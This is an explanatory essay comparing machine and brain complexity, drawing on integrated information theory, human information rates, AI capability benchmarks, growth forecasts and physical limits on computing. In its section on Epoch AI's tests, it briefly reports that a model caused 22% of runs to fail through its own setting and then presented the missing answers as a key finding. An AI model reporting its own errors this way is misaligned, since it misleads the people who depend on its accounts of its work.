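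The theory allows other kinds of machine to score highly. *Evaluating Artificial Consciousness through Integrated Information Theory* (2025) says that the theory applies to any physical material, so a network of artificial neurons with the brain's pattern of physical connections could in principle match the brain's score. In *Is a Turing test for intelligence equivalent to a Turing test for consciousness?*, the abstract of a talk at MIT's Center for Brains, Minds and Machines, Koch likewise says that human-level consciousness would require neuromorphic hardware.

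Many existing neuromorphic machines may not qualify. In Intel's Hala Point, each digital core can update thousands of artificial neurons in turn, and the connections between neurons are stored as entries in memory. By the theory's logic, this makes the machine more like a conventional computer running a simulation than like a brain. A better candidate would have a separate circuit for each neuron and a separate physical link for each connection.

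### Objections to integrated information

Nobody can calculate the exact score of a brain or a modern chip. The calculation has to cover every one-way cut through the system, and each added unit roughly doubles the number of cuts. Four units allow 14 cuts, while the 302 neurons of the roundworm *C. elegans* allow about 10⁹¹. The calculation also has to cover the system's possible states and every smaller system inside it. Exact calculations stop at around a dozen units unless the network has a special structure that allows shortcuts. Researchers have proposed approximations, but these can rank the same networks differently.

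The low score for computers is therefore inferred from their general design, and the brain is only expected to score high. Without a figure for the brain, nobody can say what ten times its score would be, even for a neuromorphic machine.

In 2014 the computer scientist Scott Aaronson argued on his blog that very simple devices could score higher than any brain. One of his examples was a machine that only applies a fixed error-correcting code, like those that protect data on a disc from scratches. Such a code spreads every input over many outputs, so dividing the machine's parts into any two large groups destroys much information. The machine would have an enormous score without doing anything that most people would call intelligent, let alone conscious.

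A square grid of identical logic gates, each connected to its neighbours, has the same effect. Splitting the grid down the middle cuts a link in every row, so a grid with a thousand times as many rows loses about a thousand times as much information. Cutting off a single corner would lose far less information, but the theory adjusts for uneven divisions. The score therefore has no upper limit, and a large enough grid would score higher than any given brain.

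Tononi accepted the result. In a reply that Aaronson published on the same blog, he argued that such a grid would be conscious, and that intuition is a poor guide to which systems are. He used the example of staring at a blank wall, a seemingly empty experience that he said contains an expanse of space in which every spot has a position relative to the others. Tononi suggested that grid-like areas of the cortex produce this experience, so a grid might be a reasonable place to find consciousness.

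The reply is consistent and may be enough to defend a theory of consciousness, but it does not support using integrated information as a measure of complexity. A grid of identical gates has a very short description, so by Gell-Mann's standard it is no more complex than a crystal. If the grid has more integrated information than a brain, then integrated information is not what people usually mean by complexity.

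Another objection is that behaviour cannot confirm a system's score. Any network with loops can be replaced, for a limited time, by a longer chain without loops that gives the same response to every input, yet the network may score high while the chain scores zero. *Falsification and consciousness* (2020) argues more generally that if a theory's predictions can change while a system's reports and behaviour stay the same, swapping one system for another is enough to contradict the theory. Supporters reply that behaviour is only indirect evidence of experience, and that the theory should be tested on human brains first.

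### Two verdicts on the same server

An Nvidia server with eight H100 chips scores five times as high as the brain on Chaisson's measure, energy rate density, but close to zero on Tononi's, integrated information. Machines passed the brain on energy rate density over a century ago, but no conventional computer will ever pass it on integrated information, however large or capable it becomes.

Engineers already know how much power the server draws, how much it weighs and how its circuits connect, so better data about machines would not settle the disagreement. Research on people could affect the case for using integrated information. *Evaluating Artificial Consciousness through Integrated Information Theory* says that confidence in applying the theory to machines depends on how well it has done in tests on humans. But even if the theory passed every test, that would show only that its score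 tracks consciousness, which may not be the same as complexity.

As long as the server draws the same power, it gets the same two scores however well or badly it does its job.

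## Complexity of behaviour

Behaviour here means what a system does in response to its surroundings. The number of parts in a system is a poor measure of how complex its behaviour is, because that number stays the same when a person falls asleep or a server sits idle. Comparing behaviour directly avoids having to decide how many transistors are equivalent to a synapse, but it requires deciding which differences in behaviour matter.

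### Variety, predictive information and the complexity profile

The simplest measure of behavioural complexity is the number of different responses a system can make. The British psychiatrist Ross Ashby called this number variety in *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956), and it can be expressed in bits. A thermostat that can only switch a heater on or off has a variety of two, or one bit. Ashby's law links a system's complexity to that of the events it must handle, and it follows from counting. If ten engine faults each need a different repair, a mechanic who knows four repairs will fail on at least six.

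The number of behaviours counted depends on which ones an observer treats as different. *Counts of mechanical, external configurations compared to computational, internal configurations* proposes counting the positions a body or machine can take, but acknowledges that this can mislead. A hand whose five fingers can each be bent or straight has 32 positions, but only 16 if two of the fingers always move together. Some movements are also too small or too fast for a person to notice.

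A second measure is the amount of information that a system's past behaviour carries about its future behaviour. Bialek, Nemenman and Tishby develop it in *Predictability, complexity and learning* (2001) and call it predictive information:

predictive information = H(past) + H(future) − H(past and future together)

H is the entropy, the average number of bits needed to record something. If past and future have nothing in common, as with fair coin flips, recording them together saves no bits and the result is zero. For a lamp that repeats a known cycle of eight colours, the result is 3 bits, because its past and future share only the lamp's place in the cycle, which takes 3 bits to record.

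In other processes, predictive information keeps growing as more of the past is observed. If a coin has an unknown bias, past flips gradually reveal it, and each doubling of the number of flips adds about half a bit. With K unknown quantities instead of one, each doubling adds about K/2 bits. Predictive information grows even faster in the richest processes, which no fixed list of quantities can fully describe. Long English texts may be an example. Bialek and his co-authors argue that this growth matches people's intuitions about complexity better than description length does, and that information with no predictive value is useless to an organism.

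Bar-Yam's complexity profile, the information needed to describe a system at each scale, also applies to behaviour. A fine-scale description of a person's walk to work would include the twitch of every muscle fibre, while a coarse one would include only the route and the time. Bar-Yam's textbook *Dynamics of Complex Systems* (1997) gives his estimate of the complexity of one human being as about 10¹⁰ bits, give or take a factor of a hundred.

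Bar-Yam also argues that some organised groups are more complex than any of their members. In a strict hierarchy, one person directs everything the group does together, so the group's joint behaviour can be no more complex than that person can manage. Soldiers marching in step are an extreme case. Modern companies and economies depend much more on specialists who deal directly with each other, and he concludes that their joint behaviour has become too complex for any one person to direct. Minai and colleagues, including Bar-Yam, think that the average New Yorker faces a far more complex world than the average resident of ancient Carthage did, and that most of the increase came in the last two centuries.

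The argument also applies when the members are not human. If a thousand copies of an AI model divided up a project and exchanged results, together they could behave in a more complex way than one copy. If each copy instead answered a different customer, the group would be more like Weaver's irregular billiard balls, with plenty of detail at a fine scale but little joint behaviour.

### The ant, the automaton and the random-number generator

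In *The Sciences of the Artificial* (1969), Simon described an ant walking home across a beach. Its path around pebbles and small, steep dunes is so irregular that it would be hard to describe. Yet the ant may only be heading for its nest and avoiding obstacles, and most of the path's complexity comes from the beach.

An ant could take an enormous variety of paths, because every beach produces a different one, but it has far fewer possible responses at each step. If it only distinguishes between an obstacle on the left, on the right, ahead or nowhere, it has at most four responses, or two bits. Predictive information and the complexity profile also need correcting for the surroundings, because a record of the ant's path contains information about the beach as well as the ant. Each measure should count only the information that the behaviour would give someone who already knew the surroundings.

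Simon thought that people were also quite simple, and that their behaviour looked complex largely because their environment was. He was willing to count much of what they remember as part of that environment. Judging a machine's complexity by its behaviour also requires allowing for its environment. When an AI model or a person copies a correct answer from a web page, most of the answer's complexity comes from the page.

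A cellular automaton can produce an intricate pattern without an environment. For example, a ring of 64 cells that follows rule 30, one of the rules that Finzi and colleagues used, produces a pattern that looks disorderly for a very long time. But the automaton takes no input after it starts, so it has no variety of responses. Its predictive information is at most 64 bits, because the current row contains all the information that its past provides about its future. It would look complex only if someone who did not know the rule profiled it from the picture alone.

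Random numbers generated from physical noise are not responses to anything, and their predictive information is zero. This is true even of a device that might produce any of 2⁶⁴ numbers each time and so appears to have 64 bits of variety. The device's complexity profile is high at a fine scale and low at a coarse one, where the random digits average out.

Predictive information therefore deals with randomness best, but it can give very dull behaviour a high score. If a machine records a billion coin flips and then plays them in a loop for ever, a listener who has heard the loop once can predict the rest, so the machine scores a billion bits. The most useful measure for comparing people and machines is the variety of their responses, counting only differences that depend on the situation and affect the result. Psychologists have measured something close to this in people for decades, as a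 rate.

### Ten bits per second

*The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (Zheng and Meister, 2024) reviews such measurements and concludes that people act, perceive and think at about 10 bits per second. It estimates how many different actions a person could have taken in a given time, ignoring differences that don't affect the task.

For typing, they start with an expert who copies 120 words per minute, or 2 per second, and assume five characters per word. Each character could be any of dozens of keys, but English is so predictable that a character carries only about 1 bit on average:

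2 words per second × 5 characters per word × 1 bit per character = 10 bits per second

The calculation excludes how hard the typist strikes each key, as well as any yawns or blinks. The same method gives 13 bits per second for speech at 160 words per minute, a comfortable rate for an audience.

Slow fingers and tongues don't seem to explain the low information rate of human behaviour. In blindfolded Rubik's cube competitions, people study a scrambled cube and then solve it without looking. The cube has 4.3 × 10¹⁹ arrangements, or about 2⁶⁵. One record holder studied it for about 5.5 seconds, which works out to about 12 bits per second before starting to solve it.

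| Activity | Bits per second |
|---|---|
| Memorising binary digits for five minutes | 5 |
| Playing Tetris at a high level | 7 |
| Typing English | 10 |
| Playing StarCraft, a strategy game, professionally | 10 |
| Memorising a shuffled pack of cards | 18 |
| Reading English | 28 to 45 |
| Recognising objects | 30 to 50 |
| Speaking, across 17 languages | 39 |

Laboratory results are similar. *Information Rate in Humans during Visuomotor Tracking* describes a 1952 experiment in which William Hick varied the number of options in a simple choice. Reaction time rose in proportion to the logarithm of that number, so each extra bit added the same amount of time. In *Comparison of Point-and-Click Performance Between the Brainfingers BCI and the Mouse*, people pointing at targets with a mouse managed about 5 to 6 bits per second.

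The table includes a much higher figure for speech than Zheng and Meister's own 13 bits per second, mainly because the study of 17 languages calculated how predictable each syllable was only from the one before it. This ignores most of what grammar and meaning reveal about the next word. A better predictor lowers the rate, and if good language models need about 3 bits for a token of about four characters, the expert typist produces only about 7 bits per second. The result is therefore reliable to within a factor of a few, which is enough here because the senses take in about 10⁹ bits per second, a hundred million times as much. Even a single neuron in the cortex can transmit about 10 bits per second.

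### Objections to the figure

Zheng and Meister say that the common feeling of taking in far more than 10 bits per second from a glance is an illusion. Vision is sharp only near the centre of gaze, and the rest of the scene seems detailed because people can look there at any time. Zheng and Meister also consider an artist who draws whole cities from memory after a helicopter flight. If he correctly placed 1,000 buildings, each in one of 1,000 styles, after 45 minutes in the air, he would have taken in about 4 bits per second.

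Unconscious learning is harder to dismiss. Zheng and Meister give the example of kittens raised among vertical stripes, whose visual cortex adapted to the stripes. The kittens saw lines within a range of 40 degrees instead of 180, and learning this takes log₂(180 ÷ 40), or about 2 bits. The calculation is fair, but it covers only one fact about the world.

*More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (Jiang, 2026) argues that the figure also leaves out the physical control needed to carry out each decision. A skilled solver turning a Rubik's cube makes only a few decisions per second, but each turn also requires grip, balance, muscle coordination and constant correction by touch and sight. Similarly, a short remark can convey a great deal because speaker and listener already share a language and a history. Jiang also notes that the measurements come from behaviour produced through an ordinary body, so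 a faster stream of inner plans remains possible, although nobody has shown that one exists.

A more general problem is that entropy describes a set of possible messages, while the study of thinking, as *Information Theory and Cognition* explains, is usually about one particular message. Saying "yes" to a marriage proposal conveys at most one bit, even if the decision was important and difficult. This is a fair objection to using bits to measure importance or effort, but it doesn't make the count of possible actions wrong.

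### How high is the human threshold?

Meister told Zimmer (2024) that the result was "a bit of a counterweight to the endless hyperbole" about the brain's complexity. The human threshold is certainly low when measured as a rate. A language model that writes 100 tokens per second produces about 300 bits per second by the calculation used for typists, as much as thirty typists. Organisers of StarCraft contests between people and programs have had to limit the programs to a human rate of action.

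The result also limits how much a person can learn. Someone who took in 10 bits every second for 100 years, without sleeping, would collect about 3 × 10¹⁰ bits. Adding 6 × 10⁹ bits for the genome gives a total of less than 5 gigabytes. Someone awake for 16 hours a day over 80 years would collect 1.7 × 10¹⁰ bits, close to Bar-Yam's estimate for a human being. If only the amount of information mattered, Kimi K3 would already exceed a person, because its parameters hold about 10¹³ bits, nearly 300 times the 100-year total with the genome included.

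The 5-gigabyte total leaves out the accidents of growth, which must affect a person's habits and talents to some extent, and includes little or nothing for unconscious learning. It is therefore an argument against a human threshold of 10¹⁵ or 10¹⁶ bits, but not a firm upper limit. K3's score, by contrast, may be too high, since some of its bits may never affect what it does.

A person with a low information rate can also have a very large repertoire of behaviour. At 10 bits per second, a person chooses among about a thousand possible actions each second, but the thousand available in a kitchen are different from the thousand available in a courtroom. The number of situations a system can handle is therefore separate from how fast it acts, and the best evidence on that number comes from tests of AI models.

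### Time horizons

METR, an American organisation that evaluates AI models, measures the length of the tasks they can complete. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that this length is the time a skilled person needs, which is usually several times longer than the AI model takes. METR times professionals in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity.

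METR gives a model many tasks, records how often it succeeds at each, and fits a curve to the results. The curve can be written as

chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ h)ᵇ)

where t is the human time for the task, h is the model's time horizon and b sets how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance is one half. If b were 1, a model with a horizon of 27 hours would succeed at 90% of 3-hour tasks and 80% of tasks just under 7 hours long.

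The leading models had a horizon of about an hour in March 2025. By November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues had measured horizons of up to 27 hours for public models, using a new set of harder tasks with checkable answers. Their paper, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), reports that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. METR needed the new tasks because only 31 of the 228 in its previous set, from January, had taken people eight hours or longer.

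The growth rate of the time horizon is more reliable than the horizon itself. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. But if the human times were all wrong by as much as individual people typically differ, the horizons would change by a factor of 2.3, so a horizon of 27 hours could be 12 or 62.

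The tasks also cover a narrow kind of work. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, points out that in METR's original set a computer could score every task, no task involved other agents, few required careful use of limited resources, and few had severe penalties for mistakes. Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, adds that a long time horizon on software tasks doesn't mean a model can do most things a person can do in the same time, such as watch a new film and discuss its plot sensibly.

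METR has begun to include tasks that require judgement. It asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. The gap is closing, since METR's staff rated the newest models' designs "borderline above the bar", compared with "clearly below the bar" a year earlier.

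### Freelance projects and office work

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika et al., 2025) tests AI agents on a wider range of work, using 240 real freelance projects from 23 fields. An agent receives the client's instructions and files, and human judges decide whether its work is at least as good as the paid professional's. In October 2025, the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of the projects. Nearly half of the failures were poor work, and over a third were incomplete or unusable files.

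Thirteen months later, Anthropic reported scores of 41.3% for its model Claude Fable 5.2 and about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Progress in varied, practical work has been faster than most people would have expected from the first results, although the best model still fails on most of the projects.

Epoch AI tested models on its own staff's work. In the first round, in October 2026, it gave six models 11 tasks, such as designing graphics and drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Staff graded the results by the standards they apply to each other, and a score of 100% would mean that Epoch AI could hand the task over to a model. The two best models averaged 65%, and a manager would have rejected or sent back the work on every task (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*).

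Some of the failures had little to do with technical skill. In one experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the word limit for other models too low, so 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then presented the missing answers as a key finding about those models. Another model saw many examples of Epoch AI's graphics and still produced a cluttered chart. However, Hong and her co-authors had to remove a simple chart-making task from the test because a model could usually do it on the first attempt.

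In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models again. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, but no model met the employee standard on any task. Two Claude models matched a contractor at analysing a data centre. On research tasks, the models tended to reuse existing ideas and keep their first attempts, and they preferred their own work to better work by people.

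### Mathematical proofs

AI models can solve very difficult mathematical problems. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 98% on the hardest level of FrontierMath, a set of research-level problems. Models have also solved problems that no person had solved. On 2 December 2026, Anthropic published a five-page paper by its model Claude that settled the invariant subspace problem, as the blog *Matemáticas y sus fronteras* reported. An operator is a rule that turns each point of an infinite-dimensional space into another point, and the problem is whether every operator of a certain well-behaved kind must keep some smaller part of the space within itself. Claude constructed one that does not, and proof-checking software confirmed the proof.

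OpenAI's results suggest that AI can handle a broad range of problems as well as difficult ones. In October the company posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, which solved or made progress on 372 problems. *New Math from OpenAI* (Mowshowitz, 2026) says the model attempted about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt each, so it made progress on roughly one in eleven. OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts the next day because of a sign error.

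### From capability to complexity

All these tests measure capability, meaning how often a model succeeds, but success does not always require complex behaviour. A pocket calculator multiplies ten-digit numbers far better than any person, and it can give more than 10¹⁹ different answers, but a short procedure produces all of them.

The difficulty of a task is an equally poor guide to the complexity of the system that solves it. The answer to the invariant subspace problem is one bit, and a typist could copy out the five-page proof in about half an hour. The proof was hard to find because there are so many other things one could write on five pages. A model might have found it through a rich understanding of mathematics, or by searching for a very long time with a fairly simple method, and we can't tell which from the proof alone.

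Capability implies complexity only if no short procedure could produce the successful responses. This premise is plausible when a test covers many unrelated kinds of work. A freelance architect, an animator and a data analyst need different facts, conventions and file formats, most of which can't be worked out from general principles. By Ashby's law, a model that succeeds in all three fields must have different responses for each. Legg's theorem supports the premise only for predictors far more general than any freelancer. The Remote Labor Index is therefore better evidence of complex behaviour than a proof is, although the proof is a greater achievement.

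Test scores also can't show that one system's behaviour is ten times as complex as another's. *General capability* (Lewis, 2026) argues that no measure of AI capability has units of equal size, as degrees Celsius do. The rise from 2.5% to 41.3% on the Remote Labor Index is a large improvement, but the newer model is not 16 times as capable in any useful sense, because the score depends on which projects the researchers chose. Similarly, a time horizon of 27 hours does not mean that a system's behaviour is 27 times as complex as that of a system with a one-hour horizon. Even very high scores can't be used to check the forecast that machines will become many times more complex than a person.

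### Where the machine's repertoire is narrower

The tests allow a rough comparison between a model's range and one person's. The Remote Labor Index sets a higher standard, because it compares each result with the work of a specialist in the relevant field. Few people could complete even a tenth of its projects to a professional standard, and no mathematician has made progress on hundreds of open problems in a year. The leading models of 2026 very probably have a wider range than any one person in work that consists of reading, writing, calculating and programming.

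AI systems' abilities are more uneven than a person's. Epoch AI found that progress had sped up mainly in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers and companies can therefore train models by trial and error. Success varies even within AI research. *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that OpenAI's agents had a success rate of 79% for monitoring training runs but 25% for writing the code that serves models to users. A person's skills vary too, but someone who can write a difficult program can usually tell when a chart is cluttered.

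One Useful Thing's *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* describes Fable 5.2 as almost as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks on a computer. When asked to turn a small keyboard with light-up keys into a games console, the model worked out how the device communicated and wrote six games for it at the first attempt. But the post deliberately excludes from its standard physical work, dealing with people, and most whole jobs, since using a computer is only one part of them.

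Those exclusions cover much of what people do all day, though machines are improving there too. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, quotes Anthropic's report that robots under the model's control solved a puzzle cube, unscrewed a bottle cap and drew a picture, including tasks it had not been specifically trained for. An ordinary ten-year-old can unscrew a bottle cap and draw, and can also get dressed, climb a tree, look after a younger brother and tell when a friend is upset.

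## Whether growth will continue, and where physics would stop it

In 2026 machines are ahead of the brain on some measures of complexity and behind it on others. The most common reason for expecting them to pull far ahead is an extrapolation with three premises:

1. A quantity related to complexity has grown steadily in artificial systems.
2. That quantity will go on growing.
3. The human level of that quantity does not move.

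If all three premises hold for long enough, machines will exceed the brain by any factor. The premise about the human level is the safest, because human brains have changed little in tens of thousands of years and 400 years is only about sixteen generations. It could still fail if people joined their brains so closely to computers that the two no longer counted as separate systems. In *Information in the Biosphere*, Gillings, Hilbert and Kemp (2016) consider such a fusion possible.

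The argument depends mostly on whether growth lasts, and less on exactly where the human level lies. If a quantity grows 2.5-fold per year, a thousandfold error in the estimate for the brain changes the date when the quantity reaches the human level by only seven or eight years.

### Chips, computing and software

Intel's first microprocessor, from 1971, had 2,300 transistors, and Nvidia's Blackwell, from 2024, has 208 billion. That is about 26 doublings in 53 years, or one every two years. But Blackwell is two pieces of silicon joined together, and each has only 30% more transistors than Nvidia's H100, from 2022.

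Miniaturisation has also fallen behind the old trend. Lloyd (2000), in *Ultimate physical limits to computation*, noted that two more decades at the same pace would produce computers that store information on single atoms. Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors*, calculate that each transistor in an H100 takes up about 10,000 square nanometres, enough room for a layer of roughly 70,000 silicon atoms. They also cite an industry roadmap in which the spacing between transistor gates shrinks only from 48 to 38 nanometres by 2037. The slowdown supports Lloyd's description of the doubling trend as a law "of human ingenuity, not of nature".

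The total computing power of AI chips has grown much faster than the number of transistors on each chip, because companies also buy more chips every year. In October 2026 Epoch AI estimated that newly sold capacity had grown about 2.5-fold per year since 2024, doubling every nine months. In 2023, in the rush after ChatGPT's release, it grew about sixfold. There are signs of a further slowdown since 2024, but they are not statistically significant and may only reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips. A longer series, for Nvidia alone, shows total computing power growing about 2.3-fold per year since 2019, so the current pace looks closer to normal than the 2023 surge.

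Software grows more slowly. Hatton, Spinellis and van Genuchten (2016), in *The Long-Term Growth Rate of Evolving Software*, analysed 404 million lines of code, mostly from 2,118 open-source projects. They compared each project's size at the start and end of its record and found median growth of 21% per year, a doubling about every 42 months. They also collected some longer records:

| Software | Lines at start | Lines at end | Growth per year |
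|---|---|---|---|
| Military aircraft, 1960–2013 | 1,000 | 5.7 million | 18% |
| Robotic space missions, 1975–2005 | 5,000 | 545,000 | 17% |
| Crewed space missions, 1968–1989 | 8,500 | 1.5 million | 28% |
| Linux kernel, 1994–2008 | 100,000 | 4.9 million | 32% |

The projects' growth rates varied widely around the median. A quarter grew by less than 8% per year and a quarter by more than 47%. Half of the records cover less than four and a half years. Hatton and colleagues left out projects with very short or erratic histories, so their result describes software that somebody kept working on.

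Software growth at a constant percentage rate would need an exponentially growing supply of programmers. The F-35 fighter's 5.7 million lines of code, at perhaps 30 characters each, take about 1.4 × 10⁹ bits to store. If aircraft software kept growing by 18% per year, it would take about 90 years to reach the 2 × 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁶ bits that describe a brain's synapses and wiring. It would then have at least eight trillion lines, which is 800 million years of work for someone who writes 10,000 lines per year. AI models could write that much code, but it is hard to see what use an aircraft would have for it.

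### Forecasts a century ahead

Two groups have extrapolated similar growth rates and compared the results with all life on Earth, a far higher bar than one brain.

Gillings and colleagues estimated that the world's digital storage was 5 × 10²¹ bytes in 2014 and was growing by 30 to 38% per year. Recording all the DNA in all the cells on Earth would take 1.3 × 10³⁷ bytes, at four letters per byte. They expected digital storage to reach that amount in about 110 years, which is correct for 38% growth. At 30%, it would take 135 years.

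The DNA figure comes from *An Estimate of the Total DNA in the Biosphere* (Landenmark, Forgan and Cockell, 2015). For each major group of organisms, the paper multiplies the number of cells by the average genome length. The total is 5.3 × 10³⁷ pairs of letters, give or take 3.6 × 10³⁷. Even an error that large would move the date by less than four years if storage grew by 38% per year.

A more serious problem is that the total counts every copy of the same DNA. Landenmark and colleagues defend this by arguing that even genetically identical organisms interact differently with their surroundings. The total may be a fair measure of life's activity, but it is a poor measure of complexity, because a large tree has the same genome in trillions of cells.

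Counting each species' genome only once would reverse the result. The genomes of ten million plant and animal species would take 1.5 × 10¹⁶ bytes at six billion letters each, which is Landenmark's average for plants. A trillion species of microbe, which is a high estimate, would add 8 × 10¹⁷ bytes at 3.2 million letters each. Digital storage in 2014 was already about 6,000 times larger than the two combined, although much of it also held copies.

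The forecast also depends on much denser storage. A large hard drive holds about 30 terabytes and weighs 0.7 kilograms, so enough drives to hold 1.3 × 10³⁷ bytes would weigh four times as much as the Moon. The DNA itself weighs about 50 billion tonnes, less than a billionth of the Moon's mass. Gillings and colleagues accept that continued growth will require more energy or a major technical advance.

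Lingam, Frank and Balbi (2023), in *Planetary Scale Information Transmission in the Biosphere and Technosphere*, compare communication instead of storage. They concentrate on bacteria and similar single-celled organisms that live in films on surfaces, and multiply four estimates:

7 × 10²⁹ cells × 6 neighbours × 0.4% communicating at any moment × 10⁻⁴ bits per second = 1.7 × 10²⁴ bits per second

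Internet traffic in 2017 was 3.8 × 10¹⁴ bits per second. If it grew by 26% per year, it would overtake the microbes' rate around 2113. Lingam and colleagues also estimate that all human conversation transmits about 3 × 10¹¹ bits per second, so by this measure internet traffic passed human speech long ago.

Lingam and colleagues have little evidence for how often microbes communicate or how much information they exchange. But if their figure for microbes were a hundred times too low, internet traffic would overtake it only 20 years later than they estimate. The date depends far more on the growth rate. If traffic had grown by 5% per year from 2017 instead of 26%, it would overtake the microbes about 360 years later. Lingam and colleagues warn that growth may not last. Their date assumes that it will, so it isn't independent evidence for continued growth.

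### A forecast of decline

*Complexity in the Wake of Artificial Intelligence* (Modis, 2025) argues that complexity is at its peak and will soon decline. Modis studies 14 milestones in human history, from the control of fire 700,000 years ago to AI in 2023. He chose them by grouping 128 suggested events into clusters. The suggestions came mainly from Carl Sagan's *Cosmic Calendar*, a Nobel laureate in chemistry, Modis and a colleague, and ChatGPT.

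Modis defines a milestone's importance as the complexity it adds multiplied by the time until the next milestone. He then assumes that all 14 are equally important. It follows that:

complexity added = 1 ÷ years until the next milestone

This gives values for the first 13 milestones, and he fits a bell-shaped curve to them. The curve peaks at about the time of AI and then falls. It puts the next milestone around 2050 to 2052, the one after that between 2085 and 2092, and later ones further and further apart.

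The main weakness is that Modis calculates complexity from waiting times instead of measuring it. The value he gives each milestone is 1 divided by the number of years until the next one. In 2022 he expected AI to become a milestone by 2033. When he decided that it had arrived in 2023, the wait after the internet milestone of about 1995 fell from 38 years to 28, and the complexity he assigned to the internet rose by over a third, although the internet of 1995 had not changed. If another milestone arrived in 2030, the value for AI would be 1/7, about four times what his curve predicts, and there would be no sign of a peak.

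The data do not establish the decline either, because the fitted curve turns down only after the last of the 13 values. The decline comes from the choice of a bell shape. Modis justifies that choice with examples such as cream mixing into coffee, where the patterns are simple at first, become intricate and then disappear. That happens in a sealed cup, whereas the Earth continually receives energy from the Sun. Even on his curve, only the additions shrink, while their running total, which he associates with entropy, keeps rising to about 1.8 times its level at the arrival of AI.

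People also remember recent events better than distant ones, which could make milestones seem to crowd together towards the present. Modis raised this objection himself in 2012, but he now replies that people remember the most important events, and that his forecast depends mainly on milestones since the Renaissance. This bias could still distort a list of the last 500 years, and ChatGPT learned from people who share it.

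His curve covers all of human society in arbitrary units and includes no value for a brain. Even if he were right, one machine could become many times more complex than one person.

### The arithmetic of compound growth

Over several centuries, small differences in growth rates have enormous effects.

| Growth per year | Example | Time to grow tenfold | Growth in 100 years | Growth in 300 years |
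|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | A slow economy | 231 years | 2.7-fold | 20-fold |
| 21% | Median software project | 12 years | 2 × 10⁸ | 7 × 10²⁴ |
| 41% | Transistors per chip since 1971 | 7 years | 10¹⁵ | 10⁴⁵ |
| 150% (2.5-fold) | New AI computing capacity | 2.5 years | 6 × 10³⁹ | 2 × 10¹¹⁹ |

Growth at 2.5-fold per year cannot continue for 300 years. The world's AI chips could perform about 6 × 10²² operations per second in mid-2026, and 300 years of such growth would bring them to about 10¹⁴² per second. That is more operations in one second than the whole observable universe can have performed since it began, which Lloyd calculates in *Computational capacity of the universe* to be at most about 10¹²⁰.

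Growth therefore cannot continue at the present rate, or for 300 years at the old rate for transistors. But much slower growth would be enough for the forecast to come true. If a machine equals the brain on some measure today, average growth of 0.6% per year would bring it to ten times the brain's level in 400 years. The brain's synapses and wiring take up to 1,000 times as many bits to describe as the AI model Kimi K3. If the gap is 1,000-fold, a model's description would have to grow 10,000-fold to become ten times as long as the brain's. That takes growth of 2.3% per year over 400 years, or 9.6% per year over 100.

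A few decades of rapid growth followed by complete stagnation could have the same result. So the forecast depends less on how long growth lasts than on the level it reaches.

### What physics allows

The best-known physical limit on computing is Landauer's principle, which sets a minimum for the energy a computer turns into heat when it erases a bit. *Landauer Principle and Thermodynamics of Computation* (2025) illustrates it with a particle that can sit in either of two valleys, one for 0 and one for 1. To erase the bit, something must move the particle into the 0 valley wherever it started. Two possible states then become one, but the laws of motion never merge two states of the world completely. The lost difference has to go into the surroundings, as random motion of molecules, which is heat. The minimum is:

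energy per erased bit = k × T × ln 2

Here k is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per degree, and T is the temperature above absolute zero. At room temperature, about 300 degrees, the result is 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules.

The world uses about 20 trillion watts, counting all fuels. At 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules per erasure, that is enough for 7 × 10³³ erasures per second. Comparing this with a brain requires an estimate of how many bits a computer erases in one floating-point operation. Ho and colleagues estimate that a very efficient chip would switch 30 to 3,000 transistors for each 4-bit operation, and that the work grows with the square of the number of bits, so about 1,000 erasures per 8-bit operation is a reasonable figure. The world's power supply could then support 7 × 10³⁰ FLOP/s. The sunlight reaching the Earth, about 1.7 × 10¹⁷ watts, could support nearly 10,000 times more.

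Lloyd derives a much higher limit from quantum mechanics. A system with energy E needs a minimum time to change from one state to another that is clearly distinguishable from it, so it can perform at most

2E ÷ πħ operations per second

where ħ is the reduced Planck constant, 1.05 × 10⁻³⁴ joule-seconds. The total energy of one kilogram of matter is mc², or 9 × 10¹⁶ joules, which allows 5.4 × 10⁵⁰ operations per second. Dividing the same energy among more logic gates makes each gate slower and leaves the total unchanged. Lloyd also calculates that a kilogram in a one-litre volume could store about 10³¹ bits, as many as 10¹⁵ descriptions of a brain at 10¹⁶ bits each.

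The table expresses these limits as numbers of brains, using the middle estimate of 10¹⁵ FLOP/s per brain and the cautious limit of 10²¹. Lloyd's operations are simple steps on bits, so the table again counts 1,000 of them as one floating-point operation. The last column assumes 2.5-fold growth per year from mid-2026.

| System | FLOP/s | Brains (middle) | Brains (cautious) | Years to reach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
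| World's AI chips, mid-2026 | 6 × 10²² | 6 × 10⁷ | 60 | 0 |
| Best conventional chips, world's power | 2 × 10²⁸ | 2 × 10¹³ | 2 × 10⁷ | 14 |
| Landauer's limit, world's power | 7 × 10³⁰ | 7 × 10¹⁵ | 7 × 10⁹ | 20 |
| Landauer's limit, all sunlight | 6 × 10³⁴ | 6 × 10¹⁹ | 6 × 10¹³ | 30 |
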